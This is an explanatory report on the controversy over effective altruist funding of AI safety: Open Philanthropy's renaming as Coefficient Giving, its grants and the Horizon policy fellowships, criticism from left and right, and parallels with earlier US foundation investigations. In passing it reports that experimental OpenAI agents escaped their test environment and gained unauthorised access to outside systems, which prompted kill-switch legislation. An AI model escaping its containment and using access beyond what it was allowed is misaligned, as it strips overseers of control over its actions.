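# Earlier foundation controversies and the criticism of effective altruist funding of AI safety

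## The funder, the fellowships and the earlier foundation disputes

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American grantmaking organisation and the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. This field covers research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Since 2023 critics have accused the organisation of using its grants to steer what AI safety researchers study and what governments do about AI, and of placing people in government and paying their salaries. Its defenders reply that it funds work that companies and governments neglect. Between 1906 and 1969, Congress, a federal commission and the press made similar charges against American foundations. Because those disputes are over, it is possible to check what the investigators found and how the law changed afterwards.

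### Effective altruism and AI safety

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with money and careers. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace its name to a group of Oxford academics in 2011 and its ethics to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, recounts that the movement grew during the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities. Its early causes included malaria prevention and farm animal welfare.

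The movement took up AI mainly through its "longtermists", who hold that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. They worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They reason that this loss would be so large that even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. Someone who accepts that premise can then compare AI safety with mosquito nets by the good each does per dollar.

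AI ethics, a field related to AI safety, concentrates on bias, discrimination, transparency and the distribution of power. Campos and Schiff describe the safety community as more technical and more concerned with catastrophe, though they add that the two groups share many concerns and that this description does not fit everyone. According to their history, one of the first AI safety organisations, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI and turned in 2005 to countering its dangers. A small group of private donors paid for the field's early work. Because donors were involved from the start, it is hard to say what AI safety research would look like without them.

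### Who supplies the money and who chooses the grants

Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2011 they started a foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy grew out of the foundation's partnership with GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective charities. It took its name in 2014 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became an independent organisation in June 2017.

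Since then the couple have supplied most of the funds, while Open Philanthropy's staff have looked for, investigated and recommended grants. The organisation calls this arrangement "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". The donors sometimes say no. In Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the staff explain that they offer other donors some of the opportunities that Good Ventures passes over, such as funding certain conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. The couple also invested early in the AI company Anthropic and moved that stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, according to a New York Times report that Jacobine (2026) reproduces in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

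The staff pick causes by three criteria, which Coefficient Giving (2025) set out when it announced its new name. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, neglectedness is how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and tractability is how much further money could achieve. Within a cause, they look for the most good per dollar. They can measure lead levels when they fund work on lead poisoning, but they cannot measure the risk of a global catastrophe, so there they set intermediate goals, compare proposals by judgement and rank them. An organisation that hands out mosquito nets can point to an estimate of deaths averted, whereas an AI safety group has to persuade a grantmaker that its theory of the problem is sound. The funder probably exerts whatever power it has over ideas through these judgements.

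A typical Coefficient Giving grant now requires active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to the organisation's post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In the same post, the organisation says it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Staff also urge existing grantees to come back with bigger plans, but the chief executive, Alexander Berger, warns colleagues in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) against thinking that they have all the answers and treating grantees almost as subcontractors.

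### The new name

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for renaming itself Coefficient Giving. It wanted to work with many donors, but outsiders took "Open Philanthropy" to be another name for Good Ventures. People also confused it with better-known organisations. The old name also emphasised openness, which the organisation still values but no longer treats as central, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). In the early years, staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts, but they stopped as the organisation grew. The organisation also turned its programmes into funds that outside donors can join, and each fund's page lists the contributors who agree to be named.

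These reasons do not include effective altruism's reputation, although Berger has since said that the movement's name carries "a lot of baggage", in an interview summarised in TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The couple behind Good Ventures still has the final say over most of the organisation's money. Other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025, or about a fifth, which was double their contribution of the year before.

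### How much money, and what share of the field

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists took the subject seriously. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In March 2026, Berger told readers that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. But Open Philanthropy committed $352 million in August alone and expected to pass $1 billion for the year. If that forecast holds, its commitments from 2024 to 2026 will exceed $1.5 billion, not counting earlier grants.

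Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of the field, had counted more than $1 billion from a small group of effective altruist donors for work on existential risk from AI. The donors included Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud after his exchange, FTX, collapsed. One of these donors' organisations now expects to commit that much in a single year.

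AI is still only one of about a dozen causes the organisation funds. TNW put its total giving since 2014 at about $7 billion. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced $4.5 billion for GiveWell-recommended global health programmes from 2026 through 2028.

Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding is harder to estimate than the amount it gives. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest of grantmakers, puts Coefficient's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025 and those of all the other funders on its list at about $154 million, which gives Coefficient roughly 72% of the total. The digest's forecast for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient and close to $800 million from the rest, chiefly Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI.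 Coefficient's share would fall to about 56%, although its grants would more than double.

These figures are rough because many entries are best guesses from public information, and the list counts some money twice when one funder pays another. It also leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety research, so it measures a share of philanthropy and not of all AI safety spending.

The funder's own figures imply a lower share. In 2025 it estimated that philanthropy for climate mitigation, at $9 to $15 billion, was about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies a field of $450 to $750 million, of which its own $168 million would be between 22% and 37%. Even a doubling of its grants in 2025 does not account for the difference, so the two estimates must define "AI safety" differently. "More than half" is a fair reading of the digest, but the share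 could be well below that on a wider definition. The funder acknowledged to prospective donors that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and said that others could correct its blind spots.

### Fellowships, foundations and the public's claim to ask

In a policy fellowship, an outside organisation pays a person's salary for one or two years while they work in a government office or think tank. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that began in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, runs the programme at the centre of the AI dispute. It has placed fellows in Congress and federal agencies.

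A private foundation is a tax-exempt charity that usually gets its money from one donor, family or company. US tax law treats it more strictly than a charity that raises money from the public, because a foundation with one rich founder or an endowment can keep operating even if the public disapproves of it, while a charity with thousands of small donors loses income when it displeases them.

The usual justification for public questions about foundations is their tax exemption. If a donor deducts a $100 gift from income that would have been taxed at 35%, the gift costs the donor $65 and the Treasury loses $35. Other taxpayers make up the difference through higher taxes, fewer services or more public debt. The foundation's investments then grow almost free of tax. The public is in effect a minority contributor, so it may reasonably ask where the money went and whether it served a charitable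 purpose.

The tax exemption gives citizens grounds to ask about a foundation's spending, but not to decide it. Churches, museums and universities have the same exemption, and few people think Congress should choose their sermons or paintings. The argument also doesn't apply to a rich person who spends taxed money on the same ends. But when private money pays for work inside a government office, citizens have grounds to ask regardless of tax, because they are entitled to know whom their officials work for.

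### The older disputes

Five episodes supply the comparisons. They appear here in the order in which they came to a head.

- **1906 to 1914:** The General Education Board, a Rockefeller charity that dated from 1902, paid farm agents who worked under the US Department of Agriculture, and members of Congress objected to private money on the public payroll.
- **1913 to 1915:** The US Commission on Industrial Relations, under the lawyer Frank Walsh, questioned the Rockefellers about whether their new foundation served the family's business interests during a violent coal strike in Colorado.
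- **1952 to 1954:** Two committees of the House of Representatives, the first under Eugene Cox and the second under Carroll Reece, investigated whether foundations were using tax-exempt money to support subversion and to shape the social sciences.
- **1964 to 1967:** A congressman and then journalists revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had been passing money through foundations to student, labour and cultural groups.
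- **1961 to 1969:** Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat in the House, investigated foundations as tax shelters and as devices for keeping control of family companies, in a campaign that led up to the Tax Reform Act of 1969.

### What counts as a parallel

One of these episodes parallels the present one when both involve the same practice, the same incentive and the same lack of a check. Similar rhetoric is not evidence of a parallel. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his lead official on AI, talks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", but critics could use a phrase like that about almost any well-funded cause they disliked.

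The practice is what the money does, such as paying an official's salary, commissioning a study or passing through an intermediary that conceals its origin. The incentive is what the payer stands to gain from the result. An industrialist who pays for research into a strike at his own mines has a direct financial interest in its conclusions. A donor who fears a catastrophe wants a particular policy and may gain no money from it. That motive can also distort judgement, but in a different way and with different remedies. A check is somebody outside the arrangement who knows about it and can stop it, such as an ethics office, a legislature, a tax authority or, for a researcher, a rival funder willing to pay for unwelcome work.

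All three have to match because each changes the meaning of the others. Two outside bodies might both pay the wages of people in public offices, but one might choose and direct those workers without review, while the other leaves both tasks to the host office under published rules. The practice would look alike on paper, but the danger would differ a good deal.

Passing the test does not show that today's practice is wrong, since the older investigators may have misjudged what they examined. A practice that fails the test could still be objectionable in a way that nobody had thought of in 1915.

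## The case that donor money is steering AI policy

Much of the controversy goes back to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an article by Brendan Bordelon that Politico published on 13 October 2023. Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to pay more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He argued that this money pushed officials to focus on the dangers of future AI rather than the harms of existing systems, and that leading AI companies with ties to the donor could benefit. The critics in the article objected for different reasons, and later critics have added other objections.

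### What the Politico article showed

Much of Bordelon's evidence was already public. Horizon's website listed its fellows and their posts. Open Philanthropy had posted the names of the first 15 fellows and the size of its grant for the 2022 fellows, $2,869,940. Bordelon combined these records with information about grants to think tanks and the donor's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, then asked ethics specialists what they thought of the result.

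Other evidence was less public. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a plan for licensing AI developers to several members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups that eBay's founder established. Open Philanthropy funds RAND, a think tank. Alstott wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already seen the plan, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and explained that the plan was not yet final. Bordelon also found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy promised ideological diversity, and both it and Horizon told Bordelon that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk.

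The article documents who paid whom and who had access to lawmakers, and it makes a strong case that the donor bought that access. Its case that the access altered policy is weaker, because it does not show that a fellow changed a line of a bill or that a senator changed position because of one. The closest evidence of an effect is a remark by Senator Mitt Romney, who said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But Alstott was testifying openly to a Senate subcommittee, where witnesses are supposed to persuade senators.

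Later reporting added anonymous testimony. VentureBeat reported on another article by Bordelon, in which a biosecurity researcher called the arrival of funders linked to effective altruism "an epic infiltration". In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, another researcher said that constant repetition was leading Washington to take existential risk as a given, often on little evidence. This researcher asked for anonymity "to avoid losing funding". If that fear is common, there is more criticism than appears in public, but outsiders can't check how common it is.

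Readers took opposite lessons from the 2023 article. *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), on the left-leaning blog Naked Capitalism, presented the story as Silicon Valley getting the AI policies it wanted. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation described the funder as left-wing. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, called the influence covert, which fits Alstott's email better than a fellowship whose members appeared on a public website. For comparison, Lazzaro noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

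### Present harms, future harms and licensing

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, gave Bordelon the critique that academics and civil rights groups have mostly taken up since. Put together, their remarks make this argument:

1. Congress gives technology little time and may pass only one substantial law on AI.
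2. Experts who depend on one donor are filling that time with the possibility that AI will destroy humanity, for which there is little evidence.
3. The rules that follow from this fear, above all a licence to develop advanced AI, are easier for rich companies to satisfy than for small ones.
4. The donor's money therefore leaves existing harms unregulated and protects the leading companies from competition.

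Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted Congress to deal first with existing harms, which for Raji meant bias, misinformation, copyright breaches and loss of privacy. Venkatasubramanian had co-written the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. In September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights, but Raji thought this loose alliance had far less money and coordination than the network it opposed.

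Venkatasubramanian warned that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention". Congress did return to AI. According to Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), two members of the House introduced AI bills on the same day in July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. One of the bills would require a kill switch for AI systems, so Raji could fairly answer that Congress returned to the donor's concerns rather than hers.

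The same incident weakens the claim that the danger is speculative. In 2023, Venkatasubramanian dismissed the focus on catastrophe as "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely such events were. A break-in by AI agents is far less serious than human extinction, and his question is still a good one. But lawmakers no longer have to rely on donors' claims to conclude that developers can lose control of their systems.

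The argument about licensing rests on fixed costs. A company has to hire lawyers, run tests and fill in forms whatever its size, and a firm worth billions can easily afford to. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the rules would apply only to the most advanced models, so the burden would fall on OpenAI and Anthropic and not on smaller developers. The disagreement is about where the threshold lies. A start-up below it would pay nothing, but would face the barrier Raji describes as soon as it tried to compete with the leading companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

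Recent versions of this critique focus on expertise. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a country that regulates drones by ignoring aviation engineers and paying new graduates and hobbyist bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. Greenwood's point is that donors have created a new kind of safety expert and passed over the people who know how to make ordinary technology safe. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, objects that people now treat it as settled fact that AI is the most transformative technology of all time. But Maréchal also finds the same set of beliefs in SpaceX's pitch to investors. If companies selling shares also spread these beliefs, philanthropists are only partly responsible for them.

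### Working on the issue that your funder cares about

Tim Stretton, who runs the congressional oversight programme at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, argued that a fellow's salary should not come from a funder with policy goals on the issue the fellow works on. The fellow may draft legislation on that issue and explain it to lawmakers, and the funder has an interest in what Congress does about it. In his view, this is a conflict of interest even if the fellow is honest and the funder is public-spirited. His argument does not depend on whether AI is dangerous.

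Stretton wanted to ban congressional fellows from working on issues where the organisation that funds them has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted only "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He suspected that paying the fellows through Horizon helped to mask the source of the money. Disclosure would let the fellows keep working on AI policy, but under Stretton's ban an organisation that cares about AI policy could hardly fund an AI fellow at all.

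The Politico article's thin evidence of influence doesn't weaken this argument, because conflict-of-interest rules exist for cases where nobody can prove what a payment achieved. But Stretton's rule could forbid too much. Open Philanthropy and Horizon pointed out that the American Association for the Advancement of Science and TechCongress also pay for congressional fellows. A scientific association has views on science policy, so the rule might well bar its fellows from the work they know best.

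Stretton also told Bordelon that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". This claim is stronger than necessary, and is true only if Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic make it part of the industry. The fellows' dependence on the donor is easier to document. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on them after the first grant of nearly $3 million, but the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* put Good Ventures' donations to Horizon in 2023 alone at $11.8 million.

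### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, then President Trump's lead official on AI, brought the opponents of regulation into the dispute in November 2025. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks cited polls in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money", meaning the donations that Weiss-Blatt had counted. On this view, donors had manufactured the public's distrust, so that distrust gave the government no good reason to regulate, and rules would only help China win the race for advanced AI. Sacks wanted the industry left largely free of regulation, and in January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported his warning that pessimism could make America lose that race.

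The polls cannot support this conclusion, because China and the United States differ in their press, politics and labour markets, and any of these differences could have contributed to the gap between the two countries. Weiss-Blatt's map shows that hundreds of organisations share donors and vocabulary. Weiss-Blatt takes this as the mark of a "top down" movement, but organisations can share both without coordinating.

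Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, raised a better objection. He told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, rather than the extinction that the billionaires talk about. If donors' money had shaped the public's fears, one would expect people to share the donors' fears. This was a good objection in 2025, but it is weaker now. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that 63% of Americans in a recent Politico poll thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The poll does not show why they thought so. By then the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were also giving loud warnings, which Americans could hear without a philanthropist's involvement.

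The Revolving Door Project, which monitors officials' corporate ties, describes Sacks in its profile *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who steered policy to the industry's benefit. This does not refute what he said about the donors, but anyone persuaded by Stretton's principle would have to apply it to Sacks as well.

### Effective altruism as a political enemy

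In September 2026, after several AI leaders called for slower development, the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name. Scribner records that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax. Two days later an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and declared that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur 2026, *P(doom)*). Forlini quotes Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accusing the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

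These attacks had little to do with grants or fellowships. Their argument was that the movement's ideas would slow American AI and let China overtake it, so patriots should reject both the ideas and the regulation that goes with them. Forlini sees a practical motive: officials hoped to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation, and they feared that a slowdown would hurt a stock market that AI companies had lifted. The movement was an easy target. In a 2024 survey of its members, 70% leaned left, 75% were white, and the average age was 32. None of this bears on whether AI is dangerous. The campaign also seems to have failed, since hostility to AI appears to have grown after it began.

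Conservative writers have supplied more detail. Wang, in the *Stanford Review*, a student paper, alleges a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-ordered slowdown. Wang's main evidence is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a week after the disclosure about OpenAI's agents. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support, and Wang traces Guidelight's leaders and Encode's funders to effective altruism. The links for one Guidelight leader include an account on an effective altruism forum since 2015, a conference talk in 2016 and a former job at Longview Philanthropy. Such links are good evidence that these people know one another, but poor evidence of premeditation. Advocacy groups of every kind hurry to use a striking event, so Wang would need to show that the planning began before it.

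Conservatives also suspect that effective altruist money reaches groups that look independent or even right-wing. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) makes this charge about organisations that warn of AI's harms. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces Humans First, a populist campaign against big technology companies, to a project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that received early funding from Open Philanthropy.

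Pirate Wires (2026) carried a more philosophical attack, first published in the magazine *Compact*. Effective altruists hold that every sentient being has the same moral claim on us, wherever and whenever it lives. The essay argues that people rightly owe more to their children and their country than to strangers, and that a rich movement which denies this will end up "dissolving America in the name of humanity". The objection is to the donors' ethics, so better disclosure or stricter rules on fellowships would not answer it.

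### The charge that the movement funds itself

On the left, Jacob Davis accepts much of effective altruism's founding idea but accuses the movement of abandoning it. In *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself*, published in Jacobin on 23 November 2026, Davis calculates that nearly $490 million (58%) of the roughly $840 million that Coefficient Giving granted in 2025 went to "long-term and existential risk", mostly AI safety. About $150 million (18%) went to global health and development.

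Davis then applies the funder's own tests for choosing a cause. Davis argues that AI safety is not tractable, because there is growing agreement that nobody has a sound technical plan for safe AI. Davis also argues that it can hardly be neglected when Anthropic, a company that presents itself as a leader in safety, has just offered shares to the public at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. Much safety research, Davis adds, also makes AI systems more capable, which most effective altruists regard as the opposite of safety. Davis concludes that the spending must serve another purpose, which is to support a small community around the technology industry through conferences, think tanks and fellowships. Davis repeatedly contrasts this spending with mosquito nets, which implies that the money should go to people who are poor and far away.

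Some of these steps fail. Anthropic's valuation reflects what investors expect to earn from AI, not how much anyone spends on making it safe, so AI safety can be neglected even when an AI company is worth a trillion dollars. A single year's grants can also mislead. Coefficient Giving's newer commitments to global health average $1.5 billion a year through 2028, more than it expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

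Neither objection refutes the charge of insularity. But Davis grouped the grants by cause, so the totals cannot show how many recipients already belonged to the movement. Counting grants to people with no earlier tie to the movement would test the charge much better.

Other writers on the left are harsher. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's rich embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the movement a dangerous cult and warns that Anthropic's sale of shares will bring the movement billions of dollars more.

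### Where the critics contradict one another

Venkatasubramanian and Sacks both think that the donors have exaggerated the risk of catastrophe, but they want opposite policies. Raji and Venkatasubramanian oppose licensing because it would shelter OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Sacks opposes regulation because it would hold American companies back against China. Licensing could have both effects, slowing the whole industry while giving its largest firms a bigger share of it. But Raji wants binding rules on bias and privacy, which a government that followed Sacks would not write.

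The critics also disagree about whether the money achieves what donors want. Bordelon's sources feared a disciplined network that was reshaping federal policy, while Davis describes a subculture that pays its own members. A network that mostly sends its friends to conferences would have little influence on Congress, while one that rewrote federal AI policy would be using its donors' money effectively.

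The facts also don't fit neatly with the claim that the donor serves AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach. A funder that wanted to protect OpenAI would have had reason to avoid that. But Stan also reports that the next wave of donations, perhaps $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies listing their shares. If that money arrives, the field's largest donors will include people whose wealth came from the companies the field is meant to keep in check.

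### Few comparisons with the older disputes

Bordelon quoted critics who drew present-day comparisons. Venkatasubramanian compared Open Philanthropy's network with the one that Eric Schmidt, the former Google executive, built in Washington by "planting various people in various places". Skaggs imagined the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby, paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that only appeared independent.

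When recent writers mention Carnegie and Rockefeller, they are usually discussing the size or style of the two men's giving. Pirate Wires likens the coming AI donations to those of ten Andrew Carnegies and expects the new donors to spend very differently. The historians John Thelin and Richard Trollinger come closer to a comparison with the earlier controversies in an article that Bunk, a history website, lists under the title *'Effective Altruism' Isn't As Newfangled As It Seems*. Their theme is that much in philanthropy has stayed the same since Carnegie and Rockefeller.

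Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argues that big philanthropy is a form of power and therefore calls for scrutiny in a democracy, even when the donor means well. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a debate with Alexander Berger published in the magazine Asterisk, he defined big philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". His argument would apply to Rockefeller as much as to Moskovitz. Reich wants philanthropists to fund long experiments and then ask legislatures to adopt the successful ones, and he sees the greatest danger where donors try to change public policy directly. He nonetheless advised newly rich AI employees to consider giving their money through Coefficient Giving, which also funds Asterisk. When he discussed the first Gilded Age, he praised Carnegie and Rockefeller for building libraries and universities.

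Few writers, if any, appear to have compared the AI dispute with the Walsh, Reece or Patman investigations.

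## The case for the funders and the fellows

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, supporters and critics of Open Philanthropy agreed that its network grew largely because Congress and the agencies employ so few people who understand technology. The funders' defenders start from that shortage and also argue that the donors were not motivated by profit, that AI policy has other rich patrons with other aims, and that a claim can be true whoever paid for it.

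### The shortage of technical staff

Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded and runs Horizon, told Bordelon that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts on new technology, in part "to not be overpowered by corporate lobbying". Until they do, somebody has to explain to a senator's staff how an AI system works, and a fellow can do that from inside the office. If nobody there can, the staff will probably ask the companies, whose lobbyists know the subject and are happy to help.

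Zwetsloot had seen the problem in 2019, when he was hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that engineers who applied had no policy experience and were risky to hire, so it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Horizon gives technical people about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy works and helps them find a post. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year, far less than a technology company would pay. Zwetsloot did not want to offer much more, because that would attract people who would leave as soon as they had to live on a government salary.

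Some of the fellows' work had little to do with catastrophes. One helped run the federal programme that gave out free Covid tests and masks. Another worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act at the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee later hired that fellow full-time, which is what the fellowship is supposed to achieve.

Congress was also used to this kind of help from the older fellowships run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and TechCongress, so lawmakers evidently do not consider an outside salary improper in itself. These precedents are less useful for judging who should pay the salary, because the association represents science in general, while Open Philanthropy was known for its concern about one kind of danger from a few technologies.

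Congress lacks expertise on many subjects, but a donor fills the gap only where the donor's interests lie. Most of Horizon's fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, so a senator who lacks an expert on pensions gets no help. Free staff may also spare Congress from paying for its own. Zwetsloot partly accepts this. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships are not a long-term solution by themselves, and he hopes for a day when nobody needs them. Fellows can also come from industry. The one in the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers, came straight from OpenAI. Zwetsloot answers that some former employees are quite critical of the companies they left.

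These are good reasons for Congress to hire its own experts, but weaker reasons for an office to turn away a fellow when it has no experts of its own. The office would still need advice and would get more of it from lobbyists.

### What the donors stood to gain

Open Philanthropy started to fund AI safety in 2015, when the subject was neither profitable nor popular. Peter Singer, a philosopher whose work helped to inspire effective altruism, makes the same point about the whole movement in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). He notes that effective altruists committed to AI safety before the release of ChatGPT, and were warning a decade ago that AI might not do what people wanted. AI companies had little to sell then, which makes it less plausible that effective altruists invented the danger to help them.

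Moskovitz later invested in Anthropic, but he promised in a statement to Politico that any returns "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said it was misguided to think that the funders or their grantees were after money. He added that the $30 million Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017 was a grant for safety work, and that it received no shares in return. The lack of shares is weak evidence against a financial motive, because OpenAI was then a nonprofit and had none to sell.

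The dates are good evidence that the donors were sincere when they began, but weaker evidence about what happened once the people who feared AI and the people who built it had become colleagues, friends and in some cases relatives. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, complains that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and wants "humanists" to take over the lead. This objection is harder to dismiss than the charge of greed because Williams takes the danger seriously and thinks the movement's friendships have made it too gentle with the industry.

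The pledge keeps Moskovitz from profiting personally, but a rise in Anthropic's value would still give him more to donate, and so more of the influence that is in dispute. Raji's complaint about licensing also didn't depend on motive, because if licences protect large companies from competitors, they do so whatever their supporters intend.

### Disagreement among grantees and money on the other side

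Bordelon's critics described a network with one ideology. In an introduction to its staff's writings on AI, Open Philanthropy denied having an "institutional view" and said that staff and grantees often disagreed. Levine told Politico that the organisation funded many AI policy groups that did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe. A spokeswoman for CSET said that some of the think tank's researchers concentrate on harms that AI already causes, and that it has complete discretion over its projects and recommendations.

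CSET is a good test of this defence. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, which was almost all of its funding. If its researchers disagree with the donor, the donor tolerates dissent. But CSET would have struggled to survive without that donor, and its managers must have known it. Disagreement among grantees also shows only the range of ideas the funder is willing to pay for, because people whose ideas fell outside that range are not among the grantees.

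The defenders also answer that rival views have rich backers, such as Eric Schmidt and eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Bordelon gave no sums for either man's spending on AI policy, so these examples show that other billionaires use similar methods, but not whether they spend as much.

The sums are clearer for the industry's political committees. A super PAC is an American committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It raised $50.3 million that year, according to NOTUS. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million, as did the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. By June 2026 its total had passed $75 million, according to the public radio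 station WYSU (2026). Meta was paying for separate super PACs in Texas and California, and Meta and Google were both backing another.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and much of its money comes from Anthropic. The company gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm in February 2026 and was then its only disclosed donor, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own money, as Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

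The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, and most of the Republicans either side backed in close races lost.

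These figures show that supporters of light regulation can pay to be heard, but they are weaker evidence that this spending offsets the philanthropists' money. Coefficient Giving committed more than four times as much to AI safety in August 2026 alone, although much of that money pays for research and training, which do not compete directly with campaign advertisements. Some of the $79 million also came from the network that wanted more regulation, which outspent its opponent by nearly two to one in the Bores race.

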